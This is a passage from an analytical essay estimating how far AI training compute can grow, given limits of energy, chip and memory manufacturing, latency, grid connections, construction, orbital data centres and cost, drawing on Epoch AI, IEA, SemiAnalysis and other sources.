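| Energy used in one year | Chips | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Multiple of the trillion-fold GPT-3 mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
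| World electricity | H100 | 1.6 × 10³² | 320,000 | 0.0005 |
| World electricity | CMOS ceiling | 3.3 × 10³⁴ | 66 million | 0.1 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | H100 | 7.7 × 10³⁶ | 15 billion | 24 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | CMOS ceiling | 1.6 × 10³⁹ | 3.2 trillion | 5,000 |

Nobody could use all of this sunlight. Capturing 1 percent of it would require covering roughly a third of the world's land with solar panels, if they converted a fifth of the light that reaches the ground. With chips at the ceiling, that 1 percent would still be enough to reach about fifty times the GPT-3 mark.

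### How much room is left

Whether physics permits a trillionfold increase in compute depends on the starting point. Forethought starts from the total compute of today's AI chips, which is much higher than that of one training run in 2020. It estimates that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these could give AI 300,000 times as much power. A 200-fold improvement in chips would bring the increase in compute to 60 million. Chips at Landauer's limit would bring it to about 900 billion, so a trillion times today's total would require nearly everything the Earth could supply. Going much further would take reversible computing or solar power collected in space, which Forethought estimates could add another nine orders of magnitude.

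Bostrom estimates that repeating evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. On conventional chips at the 16-bit ceiling, the low figure would require power equal to about a fifth of all the sunlight reaching Earth. At Landauer's limit, it would require about 330 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the world's average electricity use. Even at Landauer's limit, the high figure would require almost 1 percent of the Sun's total output. Physics therefore rules out a blind search of that size on Earth, unless reversible computing works at enormous scale.

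Physical limits barely affect versions of the argument that rely on less compute. Davidson's example of an automated research workforce needed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training, and the world's electricity could power more than 50,000 such runs a year on H100s. The human brain also suggests that human-level learning doesn't need vast compute. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of what was used to train Grok 4. Developers don't know how to make AI learn that efficiently, but no law of physics prevents it.

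At its current growth rate, training compute would reach these limits fairly soon. If it kept growing fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, starting from Grok 4 (released in 2025), then by about 2036 a single training run would need as much electricity as the world now produces in a year, even if chips kept becoming 40 percent more efficient every year. Ten times as much electricity would postpone that date by less than two years.

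## Chips, memory and the length of training runs

Manufacturing capacity will limit training compute long before physics does. For the largest training run to keep growing fivefold a year, manufacturers must make enough chips and memory, and a single run must be able to use them. In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of how far this growth could go by 2030.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

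Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years at that pace would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI asked whether this was technically feasible and left open whether anyone would pay for it. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, by giving the uncertain inputs a range and simulating the combinations.

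For power, it subtracted ordinary computing from forecasts of American data centre capacity, which left about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030. One company might hold a third of that and devote 80 percent of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, to a single run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts and would probably have to be spread over several sites.

Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and that each year's chips would be 44 percent faster than the last. It thought the best-supplied developer could use about a quarter of the world's stock in one training run. Its median estimate for such a run was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

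Epoch AI began its data estimate with the text on the indexed web, which holds about 500 trillion tokens, not counting duplicates. That is more than 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, developers should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so 30 times the data calls for a model 30 times larger. Training that model would take 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the data supply. The estimate left out text written by AI models, which Epoch AI thought could remove the data limit but would roughly double the compute needed.

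The fourth constraint was latency, the minimum time that each step of training takes however many chips share the work.

| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacture | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
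| Latency | At least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer for each batch | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint to limit their size, followed by chips. The forecast held up well in its first year. Fourfold annual growth implied a largest run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used more than twice that.

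### Packaging, memory and wafers

Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tighter one in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

An AI chip is assembled from parts made in different factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, from silicon wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked vertically, so that data can reach the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. TSMC joins the dies and the memory on a single base in a step called advanced packaging, for which its main method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

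In 2024 Epoch AI expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production. It later estimated that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. That is nearly a fivefold increase, well ahead of the 60 percent a year that TSMC had announced. Some shortages remain. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging.

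Memory production has been harder to expand. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and laptops. AI chipmakers at first got more memory by buying a larger share of existing production, but AI now accounts for most DRAM demand, so there is much less left to take from other buyers. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. Manufacturers used to increase output by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but those improvements have stalled.

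Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the 1990s the industry had more than twenty significant producers, most of which disappeared in a series of booms and busts. The survivors are wary of overbuilding, and they cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. Memory companies have some interest in customers believing this, since worried customers sign long contracts. But construction times alone suggest the shortage will last through at least 2027, because factories begun in 2026 are unlikely to add much supply before 2028.

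Wafer supply has unexpectedly become a constraint on AI chips, even though the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, compared with more than 90 percent of its HBM and CoWoS capacity. The shortage is in TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which the newest AI chips use. CNAS reports that this process was running at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and has been near or above 100 percent since late that year. AI companies can't simply outbid everyone else for it, because TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple. If AI's use of all advanced logic doubled every year from that 12 percent, it would match the world's entire 2025 production after about three years.

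TSMC is expanding, with some hesitation. Its chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI is real, and the company invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. It has since committed $165 billion to Arizona, where one plant makes 4-nanometre chips and five more are planned. It is also building in Japan and Germany. As of May 2026, customers had booked the entire output of the fourth Arizona plant before construction began, and all of TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. Elon Musk wants to build his own chip plants. A new plant takes two to four years to build, so chip output in 2027 depends mostly on investment decisions that companies have already made.

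### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Despite the shortages, chip supply is growing at about the rate Epoch AI predicted. Its 2024 assumptions imply that each year's new chips would have 1.9 to 2.9 times the total computing power of the previous year's. The measured figure since 2024 is about 2.5, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, down from about 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

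Total capacity has grown faster, by 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's January 2026 report, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. This average includes the 2023 surge. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will settle at the same rate. It is already close, at 2.6-fold for the latest year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

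Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock had tripled that year, so about 13 million were new. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would come to about 33 million, for a total of about 53 million. Installation takes a few months, so perhaps 40 million are running now. These totals are rough because most of the individual estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have ranges that span a factor of two, and the database doesn't subtract retired chips.

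The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have disclosed little about their training compute since early 2025, so there may well have been larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing four- to sixfold a year.

At these rates, the largest run is outgrowing the supply of chips. Suppose Grok 4's training lasted three months at 40 percent of peak speed. It would have needed about 160,000 H100-equivalents. About 9 million were running in mid-2025, allowing for installation, so the run took about 1.8 percent of them. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, this share doubles every year. The time until it reaches 100 percent is

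t = log₂(100 / 1.8) ≈ 5.8 years

If the trend in training compute continues from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run will need every AI chip in the world in the spring of 2031. No developer will have every chip. If one run can get at most a quarter of the stock, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, the trend will end in the first half of 2029. These dates are sensitive to chip supply, and if capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the largest run wouldn't need every chip until 2035.

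The leading developers have been able to outgrow supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's own power figures that the company's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI still used only 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. If the two companies kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's merely tripled, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply, unless spending rose enough to make chip factories increase output faster.

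Developers could still make progress at that point by adding chips and improving their methods, but they would take much longer to reach vast compute. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a trillionfold increase takes 30 years instead of 17.

### The latency wall

Even a developer who owned every chip couldn't use them all efficiently in one training run. Training software processes text in batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each one, so the next batch can't start until the adjustment is done. Many chips can share a batch, but each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. Beyond some point, adding chips doesn't make a batch finish any sooner.

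Epoch AI calculated the minimum for the hardware of 2024. Each layer performs four matrix multiplications in sequence, and every batch passes through the network twice, forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out the corrections. That makes eight multiplications per layer. Each takes at least 13.7 microseconds, of which 4.5 go to the calculation and 9.2 to sharing the result among the eight chips in a server. The minimum is therefore about 110 microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI rounded up to 120. For a whole run,

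minimum time = (layers × time per layer) × (training tokens / tokens per batch)

Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured size for GPT-4. With batches of that size, the largest model that developers could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or 233 million batches processed one after another. That leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough time for about 850 layers. The run would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. In practice, a cluster that big also has to pass results between servers, which raises the minimum time per layer to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

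A bigger model has more layers and needs more tokens, so the minimum training time rises with the size of the run. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, eight times the compute takes at least four times as long. Larger batches would shorten training, but beyond a critical size, extra text in a batch teaches the model little. That size probably grows with the model, though the evidence is thin. Epoch AI assumes that it does in its final range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Engineers could also raise the limit with larger servers, more direct connections between chips or networks with fewer layers.

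The latency wall is a distant problem for trend compute. The bottom of the range is 6,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At fivefold annual growth, training runs wouldn't reach it until the end of 2030, and the supply of chips would probably have slowed the trend before then. The wall is a serious obstacle for vast compute, because the trillion-fold GPT-3 mark is more than 3,000 times the top of the range. With today's training methods, a developer with that much compute could not use it all to train one model within a year. Most of it would have to go to many separate training runs, to experiments or to running finished models.

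### How long a run is worth continuing

Developers can also increase training compute by training for longer. Training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue for long, because a long run commits the developer to old methods and chips.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run that lasts L years has to start L years before that date. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

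L × g^(−L)

A longer run raises the first factor but lowers the second, because it has to start earlier. The product is largest when L = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year, so g is about 4.05. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own median. Its 90 percent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, training times will reach the limit in about May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers used even more chips for each run.

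Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit on run length. With Davidson's figure of four orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year, the same formula gives a best length of five to six weeks. On the same chips, each run would use about a seventh as much compute as an 8.6-month run, since anything longer would be obsolete before it finished. The formula assumes that progress is smooth and that developers can't adopt new methods partway through a run, so the exact figure isn't reliable. Still, if software progress sped up this much, developers would probably favour frequent, short runs over giant ones.

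### The pause in pretraining

The growth of pretraining runs stalled in 2025. If GPT-5 had continued the GPT series' usual hundredfold increase in compute, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many users. OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer with less pretraining than GPT-4.5, and many commentators took this as proof that scaling had stopped working.

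A shortage of chips explains much of it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them, and more likely around half, for about three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve its users and run experiments. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, and even OpenAI's was growing only about fourfold.

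Developers had also found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produced comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost of a much larger pretraining run. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have scaled up this stage further for GPT-5, but that market pressure left it too little time. Although GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

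This makes 2025 weak evidence that scaling had failed, though it shows that compute is a poor substitute for good methods. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it much better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said Grok 4's developer had "kind of tried to brute force" a result.

Larger models seem to have returned once suitable chips were available. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, dates their return to late 2025 and names Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the likely first examples. It suggests they used 10 to 25 times the original GPT-4's compute, or about 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is an outsider's inference, as neither company has published a figure. OpenAI's published loss figures are consistent with larger runs but aren't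 enough to confirm them.

The shift towards reinforcement learning has also reduced some of the demand for data, because models generate their own attempts at the tasks. Web text isn't scarce yet anyway. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 40 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what the indexed web holds. A pretraining run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web holds. Epoch AI's widest range is therefore still untested.

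The hardware for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP exists. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the current largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, the whole site would finish such a run in about three weeks.

SpaceX, which now includes xAI, owns the site and has divided it among many jobs. Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SpaceX has also agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by 7 December. His engineers had meanwhile spent six to eight months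 rewriting the software that trains and runs the models.

Larger sites are coming. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough compute for more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. A single nine-month run there would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need five such sites.

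## Electricity, sites and construction

Before chips can run, someone must build a data centre and connect it to a power supply. The world as a whole has plenty of electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that global consumption was 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects it to reach 33,600 TWh by 2030. (Ember's higher total for 2025 probably includes electricity lost on the way to customers.) On the IEA's figures, data centres will account for less than a tenth of the increase.

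Developers need a gigawatt at one site in the year their chips arrive, and spare power elsewhere doesn't help without a line to carry it to the site. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the engineering body IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

### The IEA's projections

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. That would be around 3 percent of world demand. The projection covers all data centres, including those that store files and stream video. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple over the same period.

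The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are also giving AI tasks that need much more energy. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now. Generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

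The IEA's central projection has barely changed since 2025, even though investment has boomed. The IEA attributes this to shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment, which limit how much data-centre capacity can open by 2030. It sees more room for consumption to exceed the projection after 2030, once today's investment has eased some of those shortages. The projection implies that growth in electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres will slow markedly, from 50 percent in 2025 to about 25 percent a year, which is enough to triple consumption in five years.

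The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published on 19 November 2026, raised the 2030 figure slightly, to roughly 1,000 TWh. That figure comes from its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns*, 2026). The scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep every pledge. The main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite the energy shock from the Hormuz crisis (Evans, *IEA*, Carbon Brief, 2026).

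The new outlook also shows more clearly how concentrated the demand is. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite. Together they would need about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, planned projects would use more than the local grid's current peak load if developers built them all. Drawing 50 gigawatts all year would use 438 TWh, close to the entire increase the IEA expects from all data centres by 2030, so the IEA evidently doesn't expect all these sites to be finished and running at full power by then.

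### Waiting for the grid

Before a large site can connect, the grid operator has to study how it would affect the network. The operator models the new load at the busiest hours, with a line or power station out of action, and works out which lines and substations need reinforcing. A request can change the results for others in the same area, so applications form a queue. Developers have reason to apply early and in several places, and the operator has to decide what to build without knowing which of these projects will go ahead.

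Grid equipment is also slow to arrive. Transformers lower the very high voltage of long-distance lines to one the site can use. Large transformers used to arrive 6 to 12 months after the order. They now take 24 to 48 months, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a secondhand summary of the *World Energy Outlook* and other figures. A data centre takes two or three years to build, a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, and wider grid expansion can take 10 to 15 years.

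American utilities are also out of practice at building. The grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune that demand hardly grew for about 25 years, so utilities had little reason to add capacity. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad 2026) reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that US grid capacity has grown only 2 percent a year since 2000. Data centres took about 5 percent of that capacity in 2025. To keep their share at 5 percent through 2030 at current growth rates, they would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from off-grid sources, which Howden considers unlikely.

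A more flexible connection could shorten the wait. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and have spare capacity for much of the rest. Under a non-firm connection, the customer agrees to use less power when the grid is short. The IEA recommends that operators explore this in return for faster connections. Some AI work suits this arrangement because a developer can save a training run and resume it later. Requests to a finished model are harder to delay because customers are waiting for an answer, though the developer may be able to serve them from another region.

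### Gas plants on site

Some developers, mostly in the United States, plan to generate their own electricity from natural gas instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA found from satellite data that about a fifth of the US projects had begun land clearing or construction. It thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may power data centres by 2030, though it calls the uncertainty high.

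On-site plants need more turbines than it takes to carry the load. When a power station on a public grid fails, the others can usually make up the lost output, but a site with no grid connection has to provide its own spares. If a data centre draws 1 gigawatt and its turbines produce 100 megawatts each, ten turbines can carry the load. Three spares would cover one turbine that is down for maintenance and another that breaks at the same time, with one left for margin. That makes 13 turbines, or 30 percent more capacity than the load requires. With 250-megawatt turbines, four could carry the load, but even two spares would add 50 percent.

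The load also fluctuates unusually sharply. Thousands of chips work in step during training, so they tend to calculate and pause to exchange results at the same times. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of a site's rated server capacity within a second. Turbines can't adjust that fast on their own, so sites also need batteries. To keep power reliable and handle the variable load, developers must build 30 to 70 percent more on-site generation than the data centre demands, the IEA calculates. If its range of 15 to 27 gigawatts refers to installed generators, they could reliably serve only about 9 to 21 gigawatts of load.

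Developers who build gas plants on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection also have to wait for turbines. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers were already struggling to keep up. The IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster route for data centres at scale, and most operators still prefer a grid connection. Gas will still be important to the US expansion, wherever the plants are built. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects gas to supply about 60 percent of the electricity for US data centres in 2030.

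### The largest sites

A few companies have shown that very large sites can be finished quickly despite all this. Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years. The largest site, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to run the automated research workforce in Davidson's example twice over, so that version of the argument does not depend on connecting more power.

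Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Hyperion data centre, under construction in Louisiana, will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the capacity of the largest data centre will have grown about 2.5-fold in 14 months, doubling roughly every 11 months, compared with every seven months recently.

The power drawn by a given volume of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. By then, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak power demand of 65 households and weigh more than a pickup truck. Older data centres may lack the cooling, wiring and floor strength for the new chips, so developers mostly need new buildings for the largest deployments.

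### How much will open in 2027?

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that the industry would add about 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide in 2027. By the firm's count, that is about as much as the world had built in total up to 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner had called the firm's earlier forecast of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed 25.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) answer by counting construction sites in *Datacenters 2027*, and identify 40 campuses due for delivery in 2027 with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. Most are more than half finished and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Those 40 would nearly reach Gerstner's total, and SemiAnalysis says it is tracking several hundred sites at an advanced stage. It estimates that 60 gigawatts are under construction in total.

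SemiAnalysis sells the database behind this forecast, and the article repeatedly invites readers to subscribe, so the company has a commercial interest in predicting a dramatic acceleration. Still, the forecast is better evidence than Gerstner's figure, which SemiAnalysis says he based on a hunch, because anyone with satellite images can check whether a building exists.

The more serious objection is that many projects may finish late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, whom Arshad quotes, expects 50 to 60 percent of data centre projects to take longer than the one or two years developers are counting on. If half of the 60 gigawatts slipped past 2027, that year's total would be about 30. But SemiAnalysis says it already adjusts for delays, and it has a record of calling developers' schedules too optimistic. A total between 25 and 50 gigawatts seems most likely, with much of the shortfall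 opening in 2028.

### Comparing gigawatts with terawatt-hours

SemiAnalysis's forecast seems impossible to reconcile with the IEA's. The IEA expects an increase from 485 to 1,000 TWh a year, which is equivalent to 59 gigawatts of extra continuous demand, over five years, while SemiAnalysis expects 50 gigawatts in a single year.

A data centre's nameplate capacity is the most power it is designed to draw, while its energy use depends on what it draws hour by hour. Operators install servers over many months, and they often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, as the IEA points out. They also keep some margin for peaks. A gigawatt of capacity that opens in December counts in full towards that year's total capacity but adds very little to that year's consumption.

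The *World Energy Outlook* projects 120 gigawatts of new data centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for AI, according to O'Sullivan. If that covers 2026 to 2030, it corresponds to 59 gigawatts of extra average demand, about half the nameplate capacity. At that ratio, SemiAnalysis's 50 gigawatts would add roughly 215 TWh of electricity demand a year.

This removes only part of the conflict. The IEA's 120 gigawatts by 2030 averages 24 a year, very close to Gerstner's guess for 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right, 2027 alone would supply more than two fifths of the IEA's total. The IEA and SemiAnalysis can both be right only if construction falls sharply after 2027 or many new buildings stay half empty.

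The second column below is an independent check based on chip supply. It starts from the 33 million H100-equivalents estimated for 2026 and continues the 2.5-fold annual growth in new chips. The third column is based on the assumptions that Colossus 2 draws about one gigawatt and that later chips deliver 40 percent more computation per watt each year. The one-gigawatt figure follows Epoch AI's description of today's largest sites as approaching that level.

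| Year | New chips (million H100-equivalents) | Million H100-equivalents per gigawatt | Gigawatts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 2027 | 82 | 2.9 | 28 |
| 2028 | 206 | 4.1 | 50 |
| 2029 | 516 | 5.8 | 90 |
| 2030 | 1,290 | 8.1 | 160 |

New AI chips would need about 28 gigawatts in 2027. Other kinds of server would take a quarter of the total, bringing it to about 37 gigawatts, midway between the two forecasts. If 50 gigawatts opened, there might not be enough chips to fill them. SemiAnalysis itself warns that memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

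After that, power becomes the constraint again. By the end of 2028, new AI chips would need about 94 gigawatts, roughly all the AI capacity the IEA expects by 2030. Keeping to the trend until 2030 would take about 340 gigawatts. These figures depend heavily on the assumed efficiency gains, but to close the gap, chips would have to become more efficient far faster than they have so far. Either the IEA's forecast is much too low, or the growth of AI compute will slow before the end of the decade.

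If the IEA is right, growth in AI compute will slow substantially. With power use at AI sites growing 25 percent a year and chips becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, total AI compute would multiply by about 1.75 a year. A trillionfold increase at that pace would take almost 50 years, and conventional chips would reach their efficiency limit long before then.

### Local opposition

Developers also need permission to build. Arshad reports that voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections. A University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61 percent of American adults, and 70 percent of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

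Electricity bills are a large part of the complaint against data centres. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four American grids and estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20 percent in the southern Bay Area and almost 17 percent around Dallas and Fort Worth. They also found that data centres paid only 38 percent of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused. Wholesale prices make up about a third to a half of a household bill, so bills rise by a smaller percentage. The IEA says new demand can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs. Many of the disputes, however, are in places where the grid is already full.

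Some communities want a moratorium, a temporary halt to new permits. Its effect on compute depends on what it covers and how far developers have to move. *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026), from the trade site Compute Forecast, estimates that 46 to 70 gigawatts of planned capacity in seven states could slip past 2030 or never be built, more than half of it in Texas. It considers sites already under construction much safer. Compute Forecast sells advice on these risks, and many planned projects would have failed anyway.

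SemiAnalysis argues that moratoria matter less than people think. That is probably right for 2027, because most of the sites due to open then are well under way. The effect would come later, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A site that lost its permit in November 2026 would otherwise have opened around the end of 2028, when the chip trend starts to exceed the IEA's projection. Developers can look for another county or country that will permit the site, but the new site would have to wait in its own queue for a grid connection.

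### Computing in orbit

Several companies hope to avoid grid connections and objections from neighbours by putting data centres in space. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, has almost constant sunlight. Google, which announced its Project Suncatcher in November 2025, estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit could produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground.

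Cooling is the objection people usually raise first. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates

P/A = εσT⁴

where P/A is power per unit of area, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units, and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 330 kelvin, or 57 °C, each side of a flat panel sheds about 600 watts per square metre. A gigawatt of heat would need about 0.8 square kilometres of two-sided panel. The solar array would be larger still. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 30 percent of it would have to cover about 2.5 square kilometres. In practice the radiators would also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth and would have to be somewhat bigger. Cooling is therefore possible, but it adds weight, and every kilogram has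 to be launched.

Elon Musk has suggested that satellites could provide 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Launching a kilowatt would then cost $15,000 at the roughly $1,500 per kilogram implied by the list price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. A kilowatt of power on the ground costs about $3,100 over five years at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Google expects launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would cut the launch cost to $2,000. If the satellites were twice as heavy as Musk suggests, it would be $4,000, more than the power on the ground. The developer would also have to pay for the chips and the satellites.

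At Musk's ratio, one gigawatt weighs 10,000 tonnes, which would take 100 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. The world launched only a few thousand tonnes in 2025. Matching SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027 would take 5,000 such flights in a year.

SpaceX has larger ambitions. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data centre satellites, and a few days later it bought xAI. Musk then predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. For that to happen, Starship, SpaceX's much larger reusable rocket, would have to fly cheaply and extremely often.

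Google has been more cautious. It planned to launch two prototype satellites with the imaging company Planet by early 2027, to test its AI chips and the laser links between them. In an earlier proton-beam test, the chips' memory showed irregularities only after nearly three times the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit. The laser links are a harder problem than radiation, because chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data. Google's design has 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of the cluster's centre, much closer together than satellites normally fly.

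Satellites that each run a finished model would need far less communication than satellites training one together, so inference will probably move to orbit before large training runs do, if either does. Both would still be limited by the shortage of chips. If Google is right about launch prices, orbital computing will become competitive only in the mid-2030s, several years after chips, at their current rate of growth, would need more power than is available on the ground.

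## What it costs and who can pay

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If chip production stays on trend, new AI chips will need about 28 gigawatts in 2027, which would cost about $1.1 trillion at that price. The 160 gigawatts needed in 2030 would cost about $6 trillion, or roughly 5 percent of world output. Growth in compute could therefore slow for lack of money even if factories and power companies keep up.

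### Where the growth comes from

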